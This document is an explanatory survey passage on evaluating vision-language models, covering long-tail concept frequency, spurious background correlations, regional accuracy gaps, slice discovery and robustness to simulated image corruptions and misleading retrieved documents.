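Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted how many captions in the LAION web data refer to each class. They used ChatGPT to list other common names for each class, such as "Panthera tigris" for tiger, and collected every caption that contained one of the names. Some of these captions were about something else, such as tiger sharks or Tiger Woods, so a second language model compared each caption with a definition of the class and filtered out those that didn't match. The researchers adjusted the definitions until more than 85% of the remaining captions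 were correct in a small sample checked by hand.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched the images as well as the captions. They took 4,029 concepts from the class names and captions of 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted only the image-caption pairs where a word index found it in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the image. Searching the images is worthwhile because the caption and image had no concept in common in 36% of the pairs in YFCC-15M and 5% of those in LAION-400M.

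Both studies found that accuracy rises with frequency. Udandarao and colleagues describe the relation as log-linear:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

If accuracy rose 10 points with each tenfold increase in examples (an invented value), a concept with 100 examples and 40% accuracy would need 1,000 examples to reach 50% and 10,000 to reach 60%. The pattern appeared in CLIP models trained on four datasets, in both classification and retrieval. It remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, so close matches to test images do not explain it.

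Udandarao and colleagues then built a test, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has 130,000 web images with human-verified labels. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. But among the highest-capacity models, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 1.58 points higher for each additional point on ImageNet. If that trend continued, a 10-point gap would close after another 17 points on ImageNet.

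The correlation does not prove that rarity causes the errors, because rare concepts are often also difficult. Many snakes resemble a wormsnake, for example, and a model might confuse them however many photographs it had seen. Comparing models trained on different datasets does little to separate the two explanations, since the same concepts are rare in nearly all of them (concept frequencies in the four datasets correlate at between 0.63 and 0.97). A stronger test would be to pick concepts at random, delete most of their training images and retrain the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a similar test on a style, drawings, rather than on individual concepts.

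Part of the problem also comes from the class name used in the caption. "ATM" occurs ten times as often in LAION as "cash machine", and Parashar and colleagues raised accuracy by using the more frequent name. The photographs and the model did not change, so the old score had understated how well the model could recognise the machine.

The plotted trend also averages over many concepts of similar frequency, so a model may still do well on a single rare concept. Frequency is still a useful guide to what to test. A company with 5,000 products and money to photograph 300 could count how often each product name appears in LAION's captions, photograph some of the rarest products and some common ones, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

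### Misleading backgrounds

A model can have respectable accuracy on a class and still fail on one kind of picture of it. To measure this, researchers built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographed birds onto pictures of land or water. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The two labels and two backgrounds form four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them.

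Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested eleven models on nine datasets with groups of several kinds. The results for one CLIP model on four of the datasets are:

| Dataset | What distinguishes the groups within a class | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 92.2 | 36.6 | 55.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender of the person | 81.9 | 74.0 | 7.9 |
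| BREEDS Living-17 (animals) | finer type, such as gibbon or gorilla among the apes | 86.7 | 6.0 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | collection from which the picture came | 69.9 | 39.1 | 30.8 |

The gap of 80.7 points was the largest in the study, and its groups were not defined by background. A model can do very poorly on one type of animal even when it recognises most of the broader class. The caption may contribute to the gap, since a model that has learned to associate images of gibbons with the word "gibbon" might not match them well with "ape".

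The Waterbirds average depends heavily on how common each group is. Accuracy on the worst group is 36.6%, so even if the other three groups were at 100%, an equally weighted average would be about 84%, well below the 92.2% in the table. The worst group therefore has at most about 12% of the weight in the reported average. Someone whose pictures mostly show that combination of bird and background should expect an accuracy near 37%.

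A low worst-group accuracy is not enough to conclude that a model relies on the background. Suppose a model calls every doubtful bird a landbird, and so recognises 60% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds on either background. Its worst-group accuracy is 60% even though the background makes no difference. Comparing groups that share a label removes this problem:

background effect for waterbirds = accuracy on water − accuracy on land

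The invented model has no background effect, so the remedy would be to change how readily it predicts "landbird". A model with a large background effect needs different captions or training.

### Real animals in unusual places

Images made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds can look artificial. For *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. The test covers 45 kinds of animal, each with a "common" group of photographs on one background and a "counter" group on another. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

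Networks trained on ImageNet did better than CLIP models on the counter groups when the two had similar accuracy on the common groups. In the same kind of comparison on sketches and renditions, CLIP models usually do better.

Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the groups in a way that weakens the comparison. They kept an animal only if that one CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. They then called the background where the model was most accurate "common" and the one where it was least accurate "counter", without counting how often either occurs. As with OODBench, the test is partly circular because it selects for a CLIP model's weaknesses, which gives ImageNet-trained networks an advantage. A fair comparison would choose the backgrounds before running any model, for example by counting them in web photographs.

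However, two larger CLIP models trained on the same data as the selecting model also lost more than 17 points between the groups, and CLIP models trained on other data had clear drops too. The background may not be the only cause, because branches often partly hide a vulture in a tree.

### Whether larger models and more data help

The studies disagree about whether higher average accuracy always comes with higher accuracy on the worst group, partly because they use different tests. If it did, engineers could wait for the next model to improve accuracy on the worst group.

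Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed the same or widened as CLIP models and their training sets grew. The gap was still about 32 points for the largest of the three model sizes. On CounterAnimal, however, larger CLIP models did better on the counter groups, though larger training sets brought no comparable gain.

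Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos published a much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, in July 2026. They tested 194 public CLIP-type models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars, but the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong answer. The combinations of label, background and object form eight groups.

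ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. At these correlations, ranking two models by ImageNet accuracy puts them in the right order for worst-group accuracy about 75% of the time on CelebA and about 59% on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0% scored 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars, where random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%.

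Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13, and it fell by 4.2 points on average. The losses were evidently larger than the gains, so an engineer would have to test both models in a given pair.

Training data was more consistently related to worst-group accuracy. Training set size correlated with it at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars, which conflicts with the CounterAnimal result on data size. In both studies, carefully filtered training data helped. Models trained on one filtered set of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered crawl of similar size. These averages mix model designs, so some of the 25-point difference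 may have another cause, although Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone. In a smaller comparison that held model family, resolution and patch size constant, larger and filtered datasets still tended to produce better results.

### What captions and light training can repair

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without a new model. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose caption templates separately for each image. For each template, they subtract the image's similarity to the worst-matching class from its similarity to the best-matching one. They then keep the templates with the largest differences and average the results. Across five models, this raised mean worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA.

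On Waterbirds the average rose as well, from 84.1% to 88.9%, so the gap narrowed only from 47.4 to 44.0 points. Worst-group accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling the model to ignore the background helped even less in experiments by Setlur and colleagues, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 59.4% to 61.4%. A similar instruction on CelebA, where the task was to identify gender and the misleading feature was hair colour, gained 9 points.

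Light training can help far more, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy on the worst group. Zhang and Ré first trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, which raised average accuracy on CelebA from 81.9% to 94.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%. Some groups were rare in the training images, so the classifier could reach a high average while getting most of a rare group wrong.

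Their own method trains an adapter, a small network that transforms CLIP's image vectors and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. Training pulls together vectors of the same class that started far apart, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose on all nine datasets, by between 8.5 and 56 points, so CLIP's image vectors already contained much of the information needed to recognise the groups on which it did poorly. The adapter needs labelled images from the task, so its accuracy is no longer zero-shot. A good result on Waterbirds also does not guarantee a good result on another dataset.

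### The same objects in other countries

Many companies sell one model worldwide, so it is useful to break accuracy down by place. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on household objects from Dollar Street and GeoDE. ImageNet accuracy predicted average accuracy on Dollar Street well, with an R² of 0.93. But a ten-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of only about 5 points on Dollar Street, compared with about 14 on standard shifted test sets of sketches, renditions and unusually posed objects. Extrapolating from those standard sets would have overestimated progress on Dollar Street's photographs of real homes by a factor of nearly three.

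All the models were less accurate on some regions than others. On Dollar Street, the best CLIP model was 17.0 points more accurate on European homes than on African ones, and on GeoDE its regional gap was 6.5 points. Richards and colleagues report that Dollar Street's gap more than tripled between the weakest and the best models. That comparison exaggerates the trend, because a model with low accuracy everywhere cannot have a large gap. If accuracy rose from 10% to 60% in Europe and from 5% to 45% in Africa, the gap would triple from 5 to 15 points, even though Africa's accuracy would have risen from half of Europe's to three quarters of it. The older ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points. On GeoDE, a higher score on the standard benchmarks did not predict a smaller gap.

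A regional gap can also come from the labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) corrects wrong labels in Dollar Street, gives culturally specific objects their own names and groups the pictures by what the object is for. Richards and colleagues trust the original labels because the households that took the photographs also labelled them. But if a dataset calls an open cooking fire a "stove", a model that answers "fire" is marked wrong even though it recognised the object. An evaluator should check the errors from the weakest region before concluding that the model cannot recognise objects from there.

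Regions may differ in the mix of objects too. To remove that difference, the evaluator computes accuracy for each category within each region and then applies the same category weights v(c) everywhere:

adjusted accuracy(region) = sum over categories c of v(c) × accuracy(region, c)

*Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) applied this calculation to seven generative VLMs that had to identify Philippine heritage sites. The models recognised 61.9% of sites with a high official designation and 74.1% of the others. But churches and other religious buildings, which the models often confused, made up 44% of the highly designated sites and under 4% of the rest. Weighting each type of building equally reduced the gap from 12.3 points to 5.7.

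The models were 69.1% accurate both on sites in Mindanao, a part of the country with few online images, and on sites elsewhere. The sample included only 52 Mindanao sites, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.7 to +7.5 points, so the models could still be several points less accurate there. De Leon and colleagues add that they could only include sites with a public photograph, and these may be the ones that models recognize best.

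Other recent tests of generative VLMs by country cover local knowledge more than household objects. On image questions in *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.3% for China and 67.4% for Algeria. The model with the best average may also trail in some countries. In *ValueGround* (2026), where models choose the picture that fits a country's typical values, Gemini-3-Flash scored best in 11 of 13 countries, but GPT-5-mini led in Great Britain and, by half a point, in Australia.

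The largest gap comes from *EuraGovExam* (2026), a collection of civil service examination questions. Gemini-3-Pro scored 64.8 points lower on Japan's questions than on Taiwan's, so it scored at most 35.2% on Japan's. Harder questions cannot explain the gap, because GPT-5 and the older Gemini-2.5-Pro both scored at least 68% on every country's questions. *EuraGovExam* tentatively attributes it to a problem with processing Japanese documents. A Japanese office upgrading from Gemini-2.5-Pro to Gemini-3-Pro would need this breakdown. Reading some of the raw answers would also help show whether the model misread the page or failed to give an answer in the required form.

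### Finding failing groups that nobody has named

All of these breakdowns start from a list of classes, backgrounds or countries, but a model may also fail on a group that nobody thought to list. Slice discovery methods are meant to find such groups, called slices, which are sets of similar inputs on which the model does unusually badly.

A common approach is to turn every test image into a vector with an image encoder, group similar vectors within each class into clusters, and sort the clusters by error rate. A person or a generative VLM then describes what the images in the worst clusters have in common. Suppose a parcel company's model reads 95% of address labels correctly but only 60% in one cluster of 80 images, most of which show labels under shiny plastic film. "Labels under film" is then a candidate slice. It is best to try more than one encoder, because an encoder whose vectors barely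 reflect the film will scatter these images over many clusters.

The lowest accuracy among many clusters is partly due to chance, so the evaluator needs to confirm it on other images. As a first check, the evaluator can hold back half of the test images from the search. If the model also fails on held-back images that fit the cluster's description, the weakness is probably real. To test whether the film is the cause, the company can photograph the same parcels with and without it, in the same light. If accuracy falls only when the film is on, the film is the cause, and the company can reproduce the failure.

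When an engineer suspects that a model relies on a particular cue but has no labels for it, a VLM can often supply them. Setlur and colleagues found that CLIP identified the background in Waterbirds correctly in 96% of pictures and in 91% of its worst group, although it did poorly on the birds. They also had GPT-4V mark which of 2,400 chest X-rays showed a drain. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead of the disease. Classifiers trained on the X-rays did differ considerably in accuracy between the resulting groups. Errors in such labels make a gap look smaller. If the true accuracies of two equally large groups are 90% and 40%, and a tenth of each group is mislabeled, the measured accuracies will be 85% and 45%.

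Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked from single mistakes instead of clusters. GPT-4o made 11,225 errors on 55,911 questions from public benchmarks. The researchers used GPT-4o to flag errors that came from a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of the 1,717 it flagged. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. For each case, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three VLMs was 30 points less accurate with the cue.

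With only ten pictures of each kind, a large drop in accuracy can occur by chance. If a model is right 80% of the time with or without the cue, its accuracy will still be at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue in about 8% of cases. If three models err independently, at least one will show such a drop about 22% of the time. Far more than 22% of the 194 cases passed, so most of the cues are probably real, but some likely passed by luck. Testing the models on a second set of pictures, generated after the selection, would identify many of these.

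The cues also affected models not used in the selection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.4% on the generated pictures with misleading cues and 78.8% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may account for part of the gap.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original 124 photographs from 16% to 42%, about chance level. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures with some of the cues. Its accuracy on photographs with other cues, absent from the fine-tuning data, rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its overall performance fell by about 14 points, so anyone who repairs a slice this way also needs to remeasure the average.

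## Choosing simulated image conditions

A company that installs its cameras in July has no pictures of its site in fog or snow. It can wait until winter to measure its model's accuracy in those conditions, or it can add simulated fog and snow to the pictures it has and measure how far accuracy falls.

Such tests follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, a set of altered ImageNet photographs that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It has 15 kinds of alteration, each at five strengths. The score for each kind is a model's total errors divided by those of AlexNet, an early network, and the final score is the mean of these ratios. A fixed list like this is useful for comparing models in general, but it may omit conditions that occur at a particular site.

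### Building conditions from the site

The company can list what might change in an image by tracing each step from the object to the model. Fog, rain and dirt come between the object and the sensor. Poor focus or movement blurs the image, and dim light makes it noisier. Software then crops, resizes and compresses the image.

Each entry on the list needs an image operation that imitates its cause. Fog, for example, hides distant objects more than near ones:

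colour in fog = true colour × e^(−βd) + fog colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. When β is 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A uniform grey layer over the picture would fade both equally.

The company should base the strength on measurements from real examples. Weather stations report visibility, which is roughly the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. β is about 3 divided by that distance, so a visibility of 150 metres gives the 0.02 above. To measure noise, the company can photograph a grey card in dim light and take the standard deviation of the pixel values. It could then test a typical value and one that only 5% of its pictures exceed.

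Blur has to be set relative to image size, because a blur of 4 pixels ruins a thumbnail but hardly shows in a large photograph. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, therefore resized every image to 640 pixels on its longer side before blurring it. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, chose a blur meant to cause noticeable but not catastrophic errors, and two models each lost 3 points on 100 questions. A blur strength chosen for its expected effect can be used to compare models, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how they would perform with any real camera.

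People should next answer a sample of the altered questions without having seen the originals. If their accuracy falls from 98% to 70%, much of the model's drop comes from the loss of information in the altered images. The company can set the unreadable images aside and use them to test whether the model responds that it cannot tell.

The last step is to combine conditions that occur together, in the order they arise: fog, then blur, then sensor noise, then compression. The order matters because blurring a noisy picture smooths away much of the noise. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours, for example, cuts independent noise to a third.

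### Results under 133 conditions

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven open generative VLMs with 4 to 30 billion parameters on images altered in 49 ways. The alterations cover blur, noise, weather, compression, warping, hidden areas, colour, resolution, and added text or borders. Forty-two of them come in three strengths, and the other seven, such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which gives 133 conditions in total.

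Each model answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each benchmark. MMMU-Pro is a harder set of exam questions with ten options each. The averages below cover the nine models that answer directly and exclude two "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which reason before they answer.

Most weak alterations did little harm. At the lowest strength, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and alteration cost at most 1 point on MMBench. At the highest strength, 38 of the 378 cost more than 10 points. The accuracy drops on MMBench for two model families show how much depends on the kind of alteration:

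| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: weak | Medium | Strong | InternVL3.5: weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising (inverting bright tones) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
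| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Strong upsampling hurt every model on MMBench more than any other condition did, with drops of 26 to 34 points. This is odd, because enlarging an image removes nothing from it. Saxena and colleagues describe the operation only as interpolation by a factor of up to six. The models may handle very large images badly, or the code may crop the enlarged image back to its original size, which at a factor of six would leave a thirty-sixth of it. An evaluator who sees such a result should look at a few of the altered images before concluding that the model is fragile.

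### Why a mild-looking change can cost more

Weak glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by swapping neighbouring pixels and smoothing the result, lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points on average. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6 points. The 1.6-point figure is uncertain because a separate breakdown gives a drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models alone, while a count of their changed answers implies a drop of at most 3.1. Glass blur lowered scores more on any of these figures, although most people would say the darkened image looks worse.

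One reason is that the designers set a separate strength scale for each alteration, so "weak" glass blur is not necessarily milder than "strong" darkening. The models also process images differently from people. Most VLMs cut an image into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector. Saxena and colleagues suspect that swapping or warping pixels scrambles the pattern inside the patches, while darkening and compression leave it mostly in place. This explanation fits the table, but they did not test it, as they could have by comparing models with and without patches.

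Glass blur does less damage as its strength rises. The published settings list an increase only in the smoothing. If the amount of pixel swapping stays the same, stronger smoothing would partly hide the scrambled pixels and make the image easier for a model.

The drop shrank at some step in 30% of the weak-to-strong sequences on MMBench and 56% of those on MMMU-Pro. Some of these reversals are sampling error, because if three true drops were equal, the measured drops would be out of order five times in six. Evaluators still can't assume that a model that passes the strongest version of a test will pass the weaker ones.

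### When the alteration changes the right answer

Flipping images horizontally lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points, turning them upside down by 10.3, and inverting their colours by 10.1. Saxena and colleagues interpret these drops as signs of fragility, but they scored responses to the altered images against the original answers. If the question is which of two people stands on the left, flipping the image changes the correct answer, so a model that answers correctly for the flipped image is marked wrong. Inverting the colours likewise changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a bus.

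Even a model that the flip does not confuse at all will show a drop of

accuracy × share of questions whose answer changes

If the flip changes the answer to a hypothetical 5% of the questions, a model with 88% accuracy drops 4.4 points. The published drops therefore mix correct answers to a changed picture with real mistakes, in unknown proportions. Rewriting the answers that change, or leaving those questions out, would fix this.

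The problem extends beyond flips. Image style has the largest average drop of any MMBench category over all the alterations, at 5.3 points. A photograph reduced to a few flat colours may actually look like a poster. Saxena and colleagues don't report having people check the altered images, which would have revealed such cases.

### What the model can answer without the image

Colour inversion cost 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on colours and reasoning does not. A simpler explanation accounts for part of the difference: the models need the image less on MMMU-Pro. To measure this, the researchers removed the images and asked the same questions again:

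visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy with no image

The mean visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, scored 24% on MMMU-Pro without any images, where uniform guessing among ten options would score 10%. An alteration can hardly cost such a model many points, however badly it damages the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore express each drop as a share of the visual gain:

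relative corruption error = 100% × accuracy drop / visual gain

At 100%, the model does no better with the altered image than with no image, and above 100% it does worse. By this measure, colour inversion removes about 22% of the visual gain on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, so the two sets differ by a factor of less than two instead of seven. Under strong zoom blur, InternVL3.5-8B loses more points on MMBench (15.9) than on MMMU-Pro (12.3), but a smaller share of its visual gain (31% compared with 87%).

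A model that depends little on the image can look robust. Strong upsampling lowered the MMMU-Pro accuracy of the direct version of Qwen3-VL-8B by only 8.9 points, from 35.2% to about 26%, and that of the thinking version by 23.1 points, from 50.0% to about 27%. The thinking version lost more because it had gained more from the images, and choosing the direct version for its smaller drop would have been a mistake.

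The normalised error becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. The images add 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so one question out of 532 changes its normalised error by almost 3 percentage points. Its mean normalised error over all 133 conditions is −6.8%, which would mean that damaging the images helps, but the improvement in plain accuracy is only half a point, or two to three questions. The raw drop in accuracy and the visual gain are therefore worth reporting beside the normalised error.

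ImageNet-C's older normalisation, which divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, has a different weakness. It would rank a more accurate model ahead of a less accurate one even if both lost the same number of points on altered images. With Gemma-3-12B as the baseline instead of AlexNet, Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score on MMBench, a mean of 62.9% of Gemma's errors over the 49 alterations. But it already makes 63% of Gemma's errors on clean images (9.3 per 100 questions against 14.7), so the score mostly reflects the difference in clean accuracy.

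### Answers that improve by accident

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* that mild damage to an image can also improve accuracy while making a model's confidence less reliable. They tested 13 models on BENCH-C, a set of 849 multiple-choice questions whose images they altered in 19 ways at five strengths. Averaged over all the conditions, however, each model lost between 4.0 and 11.5 points of accuracy.

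Damage moves answers in both directions. Among questions that a model had answered correctly on the clean image, 23% became wrong, and among those it had answered wrongly, 10% became right. If a is clean accuracy, the change is

change in accuracy = 0.10 × (1 − a) − 0.23 × a

This is positive when a is below about 0.30. A model can therefore gain accuracy from damaged images on a very hard set of questions, because it has many wrong answers that could change and few right ones to lose. The same reasoning applies to milder damage, but the two rates are different, so the break-even point is too.

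To see changes that accuracy misses, Sui and colleagues compare the probability a model gives to its chosen option with whether that option is correct:

mismatch = |correctness − probability of the chosen option|

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model still answers correctly but its probability for that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, accuracy stays the same, while the mismatch between correctness and probability grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The Robustness Alignment Score is the reduction in mismatch, with extra penalties if the model becomes more certain while its mismatch grows, or less certain while its mismatch shrinks. In this example, the score is −0.4.

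The hidden losses were small on average. Answers that stayed right had a mean score of −0.019, compared with −0.709 for right answers that became wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurred, answers that stayed right account for about a tenth of the total decline, so accuracy captures most of it. The score is more useful for a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, because a small loss of confidence can send that person many more pictures.

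The way BENCH-C's questions were selected limits how well its results apply to ordinary use. Sui and colleagues ran three small VLMs on damaged versions of 4,000 questions. They kept only questions on which all three models' answers changed with the strength of some alteration, then favoured those with more changes and more varied content. On the 849 selected questions, the 13 models lost 7.2 points on average. If they lost nothing on the other 3,151, the loss over the full 4,000 would be 1.5 points, so applying the published figure to ordinary questions could overestimate the damage several times over.

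The selection also shifted the mix of subjects from driving scenes towards web pages, maps and charts. Repeating the selection with any one of the three selecting models left out still kept at least 641 of the 849 questions, so no single model determined most of the choice. But all three models are small, and larger ones may be sensitive to different images. Sui and colleagues present BENCH-C as a way to diagnose failures, not to estimate how often they occur.

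### Conditions that are harmless alone

Many generative VLMs receive retrieved text, such as a product page or an encyclopedia entry, along with the image. Basavaraj and Chandel tested four open models on 2,000 questions about photographs, each with a short document that contained the answer. The models scored between 92.5% and 94.2% with a clear image and a correct document, and between 41.3% and 59.9% under stress. Each stress score is an average over three kinds of stress applied separately: false documents added to the correct one, damaged images without documents, and a false document that contradicts the image.

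Another part of the experiment did combine conditions. The researchers blurred the images heavily, added 20 false documents, or did both. They published the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate ones, from which one can calculate accuracy under both:

| Model | Clear image, correct document | Heavy blur | 20 false documents added | Both, if the effects simply added up | Both, from the published interaction |
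|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7 | 97 | 48.7 | 53 | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2 | 97 | 36.6 | 39 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9 | 95 | 28.1 | 29 | 5 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 92.5 | 95 | 20.2 | 23 | 6 |

Heavy blur alone seems to improve accuracy slightly, because the models then rely on the document, which is correct. An engineer who tested only blur would therefore exclude it from the test conditions. With the false documents present, the model needs the image to tell which document is right, and the same blur removes most of the remaining accuracy, leaving it close to the 5% that a model would get by copying one of the 21 documents at random.

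A fix that raises accuracy under one condition can lower it under another. Basavaraj and Chandel tried replacing the model's answer with its image-only answer whenever the two differed. This raised accuracy by 24 to 48 points when the image was clear and accompanied by 20 false documents, but lowered it by 47 to 53 points when the image was blurred and the document was correct.

Three of the four models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and all four are older than today's leading systems. The researchers also tested the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 60.2% when the document contradicted the image. They did not test it with blur and false documents together.

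Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten conditions that are either on or off make 1,024 combinations. The ten conditions make only 45 pairs, and many of those never occur. The company can measure the brightness, blur and noise of each of its past pictures, then give each simulated image all three values from one picture. Its simulated night images will then be dark, noisy and blurred together if the real ones are.

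### Whether artificial conditions predict natural ones

A model that handles simulated damage well may still fail on natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that training on artificially altered images can help with real changes in texture and fine image detail, but not with a change such as a new geographic region. The two results are compatible if a simulation predicts performance only under natural shifts that change the picture in a similar way. Simulated blur may then predict performance on blurred photographs, but there is no reason to expect it to predict whether a model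 recognises stoves in another country.

Later evidence from CLIP-type models also gives little support for using accuracy on simulated shifts to predict accuracy on natural ones in general. OpenAI's CLIP does well on many natural shifts, but Wang, Jia and colleagues found it weak on artificially altered images, so its low score on the artificial tests would have been a misleading guide to its performance on the natural ones. A positive correlation between the two kinds of accuracy is not enough to show that one helps predict the other. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under simulated fog and accuracy on newly collected pictures both follow accuracy on the standard test set almost exactly, so they must correlate with each other. Partial correlation is a better test because it removes the influence of accuracy on the standard test set.

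One artificial condition may not even predict another. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (Chandhok and Tandon, 2024) compared four models on photographs from the 20-class PASCAL VOC dataset. BLIP-2 was the least accurate on clean images, at 81.0%, but the most accurate under strong Gaussian noise, at 67.0% to CoCa's 52.8%. In strong fog, CoCa led BLIP-2 by 91.5% to 79.0%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that an average over artificial conditions can hide a change in ranking that matters to the buyer.

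Natural changes vary as much as simulated ones. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested models on ImageNet photographs that people had labelled for ten natural factors, such as an unusual pose or a small object. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than ImageNet-trained models on six of the factors, including size, shape and texture, and worse on pose and partly visible objects. Among CLIP models, those trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual poses and backgrounds. A single measure of "natural robustness" would hide these differences, so there is no single natural quantity for a score on simulated images to predict.

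More realistic simulation may narrow the gap. Tu and colleagues also used 3D Common Corruptions, which uses a scene's geometry to alter a photograph, for example by putting only near objects in focus. CLIP models with convolutional image encoders were more stable under these changes than those with patch-based encoders, a newer design. ImageNet-D goes further and uses an image generator to create objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. Generated images can show combinations that would be hard to photograph, but the generator may draw the wrong object, so people have to check the labels. Greater realism also does not prove that a simulation predicts performance better, and testing whether it does requires real pictures of the same change.

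The company can run that check once the first fog arrives. Suppose it labels 200 foggy pictures in November and compares two models:

| | Clear pictures | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88 | 81 | 72 |
| Model B | 86 | 83 | 78 |

Simulated fog lowers A's accuracy by 7 points and B's by 3, while real fog lowers them by 16 and 8, so the simulation predicts accuracy in real fog poorly. But B scores higher than A in both simulated and real fog, while A scores higher on the clear pictures. The company would have chosen correctly in July if it had used the simulation. With 200 pictures, a 6-point lead could still be partly luck, and two models are a weak test of a ranking, so the company should test more pictures and more models before relying on simulated fog at its other sites.

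## Testing robot models in simulated environments

The company with the outdoor cameras could check its simulated fog by labelling 200 real pictures, but testing a real robot requires somebody to set up the scene, watch each attempt and put everything back. Developers therefore run most tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulators. A robot's surroundings are also harder to simulate than fog, because the simulator has to work out what happens after every movement.

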